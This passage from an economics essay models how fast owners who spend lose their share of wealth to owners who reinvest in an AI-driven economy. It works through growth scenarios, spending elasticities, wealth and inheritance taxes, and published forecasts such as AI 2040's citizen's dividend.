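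AI could make the commitment stronger. People die, quarrel and reinterpret their instructions, but an AI may be much easier to bind to a fixed policy. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how decision-makers could write a constitution for an institution, then give an advanced AI the goal of enforcing it and the power to do so. A family could do something similar on a small scale, with a rule that its fund must reinvest nearly all its earnings.

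If such rules cut the share of wealth passing to spendthrift heirs in each generation from a tenth to a hundredth, the mixed group would still have 29 percent of all wealth after ten generations, instead of 15 percent.

But the commitment lasts only as long as the law protects it. The fee tail, a legal device once used in much of the Western world, kept land in the family by stopping heirs from selling it. Most Western countries abolished it one to two centuries ago. An AI trustee that followed the founder's instructions perfectly would still lose the fund if a court gave the money to the heirs.

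A very strict commitment also defeats its purpose. Heirs who can never spend the fund get nothing from it except knowing that it is large, and a founder who forbids any change rules out spending even if good reasons for it arise later.

### Owners who never mean to consume

Some owners might be willing to reinvest for ever. In a talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described what he called locust-like values, which favour growing and consuming resources as fast as possible with no further use in mind. An owner who wants to use its wealth eventually can match such a rival's saving for a time, but can keep its share only by never spending. If two equally wealthy owners have reinvested everything and one then starts spending 4 percent of its wealth a year, the spender's share of their combined wealth falls from half to a tenth in about 54 years.

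Carlsmith imagines locusts that burn all of a new galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. Someone who wanted the galaxy for anything else, even for making paperclips, would refuse. Two such owners could also agree not to waste galaxies in a race, because both would benefit. The locusts would have no reason to join the agreement, since they like burning things.

How much a 1 percent advantage matters depends on the kind of contest. Suppose it raised a locust-like owner's growth rate from 10 to 10.1 percent, with no offsetting loss. By the time the economy was using the Sun's whole output, the share of wealth held by other owners who reinvested everything would have fallen only from 90 to about 87 percent. In a race for unclaimed territory, though, a small lead can be decisive. On a million-year journey, a ship that travelled 1 percent faster than its rival would arrive almost 10,000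 years sooner.

Even then, the locusts might not be able to take territory that others had already settled. A commenter on the talk thought there was about an 80 percent chance that defenders have the advantage in space. Carlsmith is less sure. He also conceded that he had chosen the most awkward opponent out of all possible values, and that such an opponent may never appear.

He does see a pull in that direction, however. Organisations that come to value growth for its own sake may outcompete those that value it only as a means, so competition could make them more common without anyone planning it. If every AI obeys its owner, a person or an institution still has to give the order to grow without end. A trust could end up with that order by accident if its founder forbade the trustees to spend and died without saying what the money was for.

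A law that made every owner spend at least 4 percent of its wealth each year would remove such a trust's advantage over people who spend 4 percent anyway. It wouldn't protect owners who spend half their income when returns are very high, because they would still spend far more than the minimum. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need some limits on competition from locust-like values, but he worries about the power a government would need to enforce them, which it could also use to stop people from doing much else.

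## Generations, years or months: worked scenarios

The highest growth forecasts for an AI economy are about forty times the lowest, and few forecasters mention how much owners will spend. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave the lowest forecasts, 2.5 to 3.5 percent a year. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* collects the higher ones. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested 10 to 15 percent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote of 30 percent "and beyond". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, tells people to plan for an economy that doubles every year.

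Each scenario in the table pairs a return with a spending rule. The consumer starts with 90 percent of all wealth, and returns compound once a year except in the last row, where they compound monthly.

| Scenario | Return | Consumer's spending | Share after 5 years | After 20 | After 50 | Time from 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow growth | 5% a year | Two-fifths of income | 89% | 86% | 77% | 229 years |
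| Explosive growth, spending keeps up | 30% a year | Half of income | 83% | 44% | 2% | 36 years |
| Yearly doubling, fixed spending | 100% a year | 4% of starting wealth, never more | 89.6% | 89.6% | 89.6% | Never |
| Unequal returns | 30%, against 33.5% for the other owner | 4% of wealth, as the other owner does | 89% | 84% | 70% | 165 years |
| Monthly doubling | 100% a month | Half of income | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 15 months |

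The first scenario is roughly the economists' world. Total wealth grows by 3.2 percent a year at the start, and the consumer's share of it falls by four percentage points in twenty years. Ordinary swings in share prices could easily hide a change that small.

In the second, the 30 percent is a return, and the economy at first grows by only 16.5 percent because consumers own most of it. If a forecaster means that output will grow by 30 percent from the start, and consumers still spend half their income, the return must be about 55 percent. The fall then takes 23 years instead of 36.

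The third scenario has much faster growth and almost no loss, partly because 4 percent is a small sum but also because the consumer's spending stays fixed as its income grows. Suppose it spent half of its first year's income, which equals half its starting fortune, and then spent the same amount every year. It would still keep 82 percent of all wealth forever. If its spending started at that level but rose with its income, its share would fall to 10 percent in 15 years.

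The monthly scenario assumes machines far beyond those in Binder's calculation. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* makes a case for growth nearly as fast. Some complex organisms copy themselves in days, so a machine economy that took a few months to double might be slow by comparison. If it doubled every three months, the consumer's fall would take nearly four years.

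I find the spending in this scenario harder to believe than the machines. A consumer with $1 million would spend $500,000 in the first month and $219 million in the sixteenth. Total wealth would have grown about 4,400-fold by the time the consumer's share reached 10 percent. Within four years the economy would need the Sun's entire energy output, so growth would have stopped before the dates in the later columns of that row.

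### Changing one input at a time

Inputs are easier to compare if returns compound continuously. The second scenario then has a growth gap of exactly 15 percentage points a year, and the fall takes 29 years instead of 36. The next table changes one input at a time from that baseline. I ordered the inputs by the size of their effect over the range that seems plausible.

| Input | Baseline | Changed value | Time to reach 10% |
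|---|---|---|---|
| How spending responds to wealth | In step (elasticity 1) | Elasticity 0.9 | 41 years |
| | | Elasticity 0.7 | Never, settles at 47% |
| | | Fixed sum | Never, settles at 82% |
| Total growth | No limit | Stops at 100-fold | Never, stops at 25% |
| | | Stops at 1,000-fold | 29 years |
| Return | 30% | 10% | 88 years |
| | | 100% | 9 years |
| Return gap | None | Reinvestor earns 3.5 points more | 24 years |
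| | | Reinvestor earns 1.75 times as much | 12 years |
| | | Consumer earns 1.75 times as much | 117 years |
| Starting share | 90% | 50% | 15 years |
| | | 99% | 45 years |
| Private scale effect | None | Each doubling of wealth raises the return by 6% | 25 years |
| | | Each doubling of wealth doubles the return | Never, consumer takes everything |

The first two inputs determine whether the fall happens at all. At Straub's elasticity of about 0.7, the consumer ends up with nearly half of all wealth, but at 0.9 the consumer ends up with almost none. The elasticity is the most important number in the table, and it is also one of the least certain because Straub's estimate comes from ordinary households.

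The consumer falls to 10 percent when the economy has grown about 730-fold, and keeps more than 10 percent only if growth reaches its ceiling before then.

The rate of return and the return gap mostly affect when owners who consume lose ground, and the gap matters much more if it grows in proportion to returns than if it stays at a few percentage points.

Private scale effects rank last only because the measured ones are small. The 6 percent in the table assumes that the size of a fortune explains the whole difference in returns in the Swedish data, which the researchers doubt. A strong scale effect would rank first because it would reverse the result. If the consumer's 90 percent were a single fortune, the consumer would own everything after about seven years.

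The order also depends on the baseline. The consumer with an elasticity of 0.7 spends 15 percent of its wealth in the first year. At a 10 percent return, it spends more than it earns, and its share of all wealth falls to a tenth in 22 years. If only the return changes, its share settles at 47 percent with a 30 percent return and at 84 percent with a 100 percent return. Faster growth protects this owner, so whether explosive growth hurts consumers depends on a single assumption about their spending habits.

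Other results survive almost any choice of spending rule. An owner who spends its entire return, but no capital, loses ground at exactly the rate of return, so it takes at least

years = 4.39 / return

to fall from 90 to 10 percent. At 5 percent that is 88 years. At Binder's fastest rate, 0.95 a year, it is 4.6 years. To fall within a single year, this owner would need to live in an economy whose capital doubled about every eight weeks, and an owner who spent half of its income would need one that doubled every four. So "months" is out of reach at any growth rate that anyone has derived from the existing economy, unless owners sell off their capital or somebody shuts them out of the best investments.

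A large head start also remains little protection for owners who consume, since starting with 99 percent of all wealth instead of 90 percent gives them only 16 more years in the baseline.

### The tax that would stop the loss

Consumers could keep their spending habits and still hold a share of wealth if the state kept transferring capital to them. The growth gap, D, and the consumers' share of wealth, x, determine the tax needed to do this.

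Without any tax, the gap reduces the consumers' share by D × x × (1 − x) a year. Now let the state tax all wealth at a rate t and pay the proceeds to consumers, who keep the money as capital. They pay a fraction x of the tax themselves, so their net gain is t × (1 − x) of all wealth each year. The share stops moving when the gain equals the loss:

t × (1 − x) = D × x × (1 − x)

x = t / D

With a gap of 15 points, consumers need a yearly tax of 7.5 percent on all wealth to hold a 50 percent share, and 13.5 percent to hold 90 percent. If the tax rate equals the gap, consumers eventually own everything.

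The consumers' share of wealth approaches this level whether it starts above or below it. With a 7.5 percent tax, consumers who start with 90 percent of all wealth would have 74 percent after twenty years and 54 percent after fifty. If the state waited twenty years to introduce the tax, their share would fall to 31 percent and then rise back towards 50 percent, as long as the state could still collect the tax.

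If consumers save half of their income, a fixed wealth tax would fit only one growth rate. Keeping their share of wealth at 50 percent requires a wealth tax of 2.5 percent when the return is 10 percent, and 25 percent when the return is 100 percent. Both taxes equal a quarter of total returns, so a legislature that didn't know how fast the economy would grow would do better to tax returns at 25 percent than wealth at 7.5 percent. If consumers instead spend a fixed fraction of their wealth, a fixed wealth tax would work better, because the gap between their growth rate and that of reinvestors is the same at any return.

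Taxing land and other natural resources would partly offset the loss. Trammell notes that such a tax can't raise more than the resources earn, which is about 5 percent of world income. If the state collected all of that and paid it to consumers who invested every payment and saved half of their other income, their share would settle at 10 percent, whatever the return.

He also favours taxing large inheritances, since people care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend themselves, so such a tax should do less to discourage saving. But here it would be collected too rarely. In the baseline, an inheritance tax of 49 percent every thirty years would restore an equal division between the two groups, but consumers' share would fall to about 1 percent just before each payment. Zvi Mowshowitz also points out that the very rich may no longer die.

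The tax that the formula requires depends heavily on how much of the payments people spend. If they spend half of each payment, the tax has to double, to 15 percent of all wealth in the baseline. If they spend nine-tenths, it would have to be 75 percent, far more than the 30 percent that capital earns. A rule that makes people keep the payments invested could matter more than the tax rate.

It also treats the growth gap as fixed. Taxed owners may save less, which would slow the economy but also narrow the gap, so a smaller tax would be enough. Even if nobody changes their habits, the tax reduces growth. With consumers holding half, the baseline economy's growth rate stays at 22.5 percent instead of climbing towards 30 percent as the reinvestors' share grows.

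Owners can also avoid a tax by investing in another country. Trammell imagines an investor who has equal amounts of capital in two countries when one raises its tax. If the investor puts all new investment into the other country, it will hold twice as much of the capital as the first after around a decade at a 5 percent return, but within a year at 100 percent. By the same reasoning, it would take about a year and a half at 30 percent. Trammell expects that robot factories could run almost anywhere, including international waters and space, so he thinks a tax like this would need agreement among nearly all countries.

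A consumption tax, which economists often prefer because it doesn't discourage saving, would fail here. A reinvestor who never consumes would never pay it, so consumers would be paying one another. Trammell accepts that even if the revenue from a flat consumption tax were shared out equally, all the capital would still end up in a few hands. A compulsory minimum level of spending would work by slowing the reinvestors down, but Mowshowitz objects that it would make them waste enormous amounts of resources.

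### Published scenarios with dates and amounts

The most detailed published scenario is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from July 2026. It recommends a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040, and predicts what would follow. In a footnote quoted by a reader of the project's announcement, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or 70 percent a year on average, and the average person's real wealth grows by the same factor.

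A large change in shares may not show up in an average. If consumers started that decade with 90 percent of all wealth and saved half of their income, their wealth would grow about 40-fold while the total grew 200-fold, and their share would fall to 18 percent. If they saved nine-tenths of their income, their share would fall only to about 83 percent. So with growth on this scale, most of the fall could happen within ten years if spending kept up with income.

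The scenario's main safeguard is a citizen's dividend. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. A recipient who spent $100,000 of the 2035 payment would save 94 percent of it, which is close to what the transfer formula assumes. Recipients would have to develop more expensive tastes very quickly to lose ground on that income. But the dividend lasts only as long as governments keep paying it.

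The share formula also applies to Alexander's example about countries. If the United States and China started with equal economies and grew by 150 percent and 100 percent a year, the American economy would be nine times as large as China's after ten years. China would then have about 10 percent of their combined output. If China had started with 90 percent, its share would have taken almost twenty years to fall to 10 percent. In the scenario, governments deal with this by confining the fastest growth to special zones that all sides monitor.

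The epilogue has drawn the most criticism over ownership. In it, everyone receives claims on space and can sell them, so people who were already rich can end up with far more than an equal share. Critics compare this with Russia in the 1990s, when many people sold their privatisation vouchers cheaply and a few buyers gained control of the companies. The critics want claims that nobody can sell, or distributions spread over centuries.

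A commenter on *AI 2040* at the Alignment Forum doubted that the sales would be widespread, because there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of holders. That could be right at first. If the claims were worth ten times all other wealth, buyers who owned half of that other wealth could afford only a twentieth of the claims. But holders who sell at a fair price lose no wealth unless they spend the money.

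Spreading the distributions out over time would help only if they came often enough. At the baseline gap, consumers who received half of everything would hold 10 percent after 15 years. If the next distribution came after a century, they would spend the remaining 85 years with less than 10 percent.

Trammell and Patel's December 2025 essay estimates how unequal incomes would become, but not when. It uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. American wealth has a Gini of about 0.75. If everyone saves and earns alike, they expect the income Gini to settle at something like 0.95, while no country has recorded one above 0.63.

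We can make a rough estimate of how quickly saving habits alone could produce a change of that size. Suppose 99 percent of people are equally rich consumers who spend half of their income, and the other 1 percent are equally rich reinvestors. The consumers then own 24 percent of wealth at a Gini of 0.75 and 4 percent at a Gini of 0.95. Going from the first to the second takes about 40 years at a return of 10 percent, 14 years at 30 percent and 4 years at 100 percent. Real wealth is not divided nearly so neatly, and Trammell gets to 0.95 differently, by looking at who owns shares and who owns only a house.

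Writers who are relaxed about this are usually thinking of living standards. Tabarrok (2026), in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, calculates that if AI raises growth from 2 to 5 percent a year for ten years, labour's share of national income can fall from 60 to 45 percent without leaving workers as a group poorer than they would have been at 2 percent growth. If growth rises to 10 percent, labour's share can fall to 28 percent.

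Small transfers would be enough to protect living standards. Astral Codex Ten estimates that redistributing 1 percent of wealth after hundredfold growth, or 0.0001 percent after millionfold growth, would keep people without savings as well off as they are today. But in the baseline scenario, keeping half of all wealth requires a transfer of 7.5 percent every year for as long as growth lasts. Mowshowitz would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth in a world where other people own galaxies, although he grants that great wealth tends to turn into power.

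*Liberalism Forever* (2026) questions whether concentration should be projected forward like this. Marx did so for industrial capitalism, and he was wrong because liberal institutions responded, and wages rose, inequality fell and political power spread. The comparison is fair for politics, since the tax rate t represents a political response. It is weaker for wages, which rose partly because machines needed workers. The response would also have to come sooner, because consumers' share of all wealth falls from 90 percent to 50 percent in about 15 years in the baseline, and in a little over four years at a return of 100 percent.

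Simon Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* rejects this kind of calculation altogether. Lermen thinks that people who expect to trade AI shares for galaxies show "a huge lack of imagination", because nothing guarantees that property rights will survive such a change. The calculation applies only while they do. Courts would have to protect the same fortunes for 229 years in the slow-growth scenario but only 15 months in the monthly one, although total wealth would grow more than four-thousandfold in those months.
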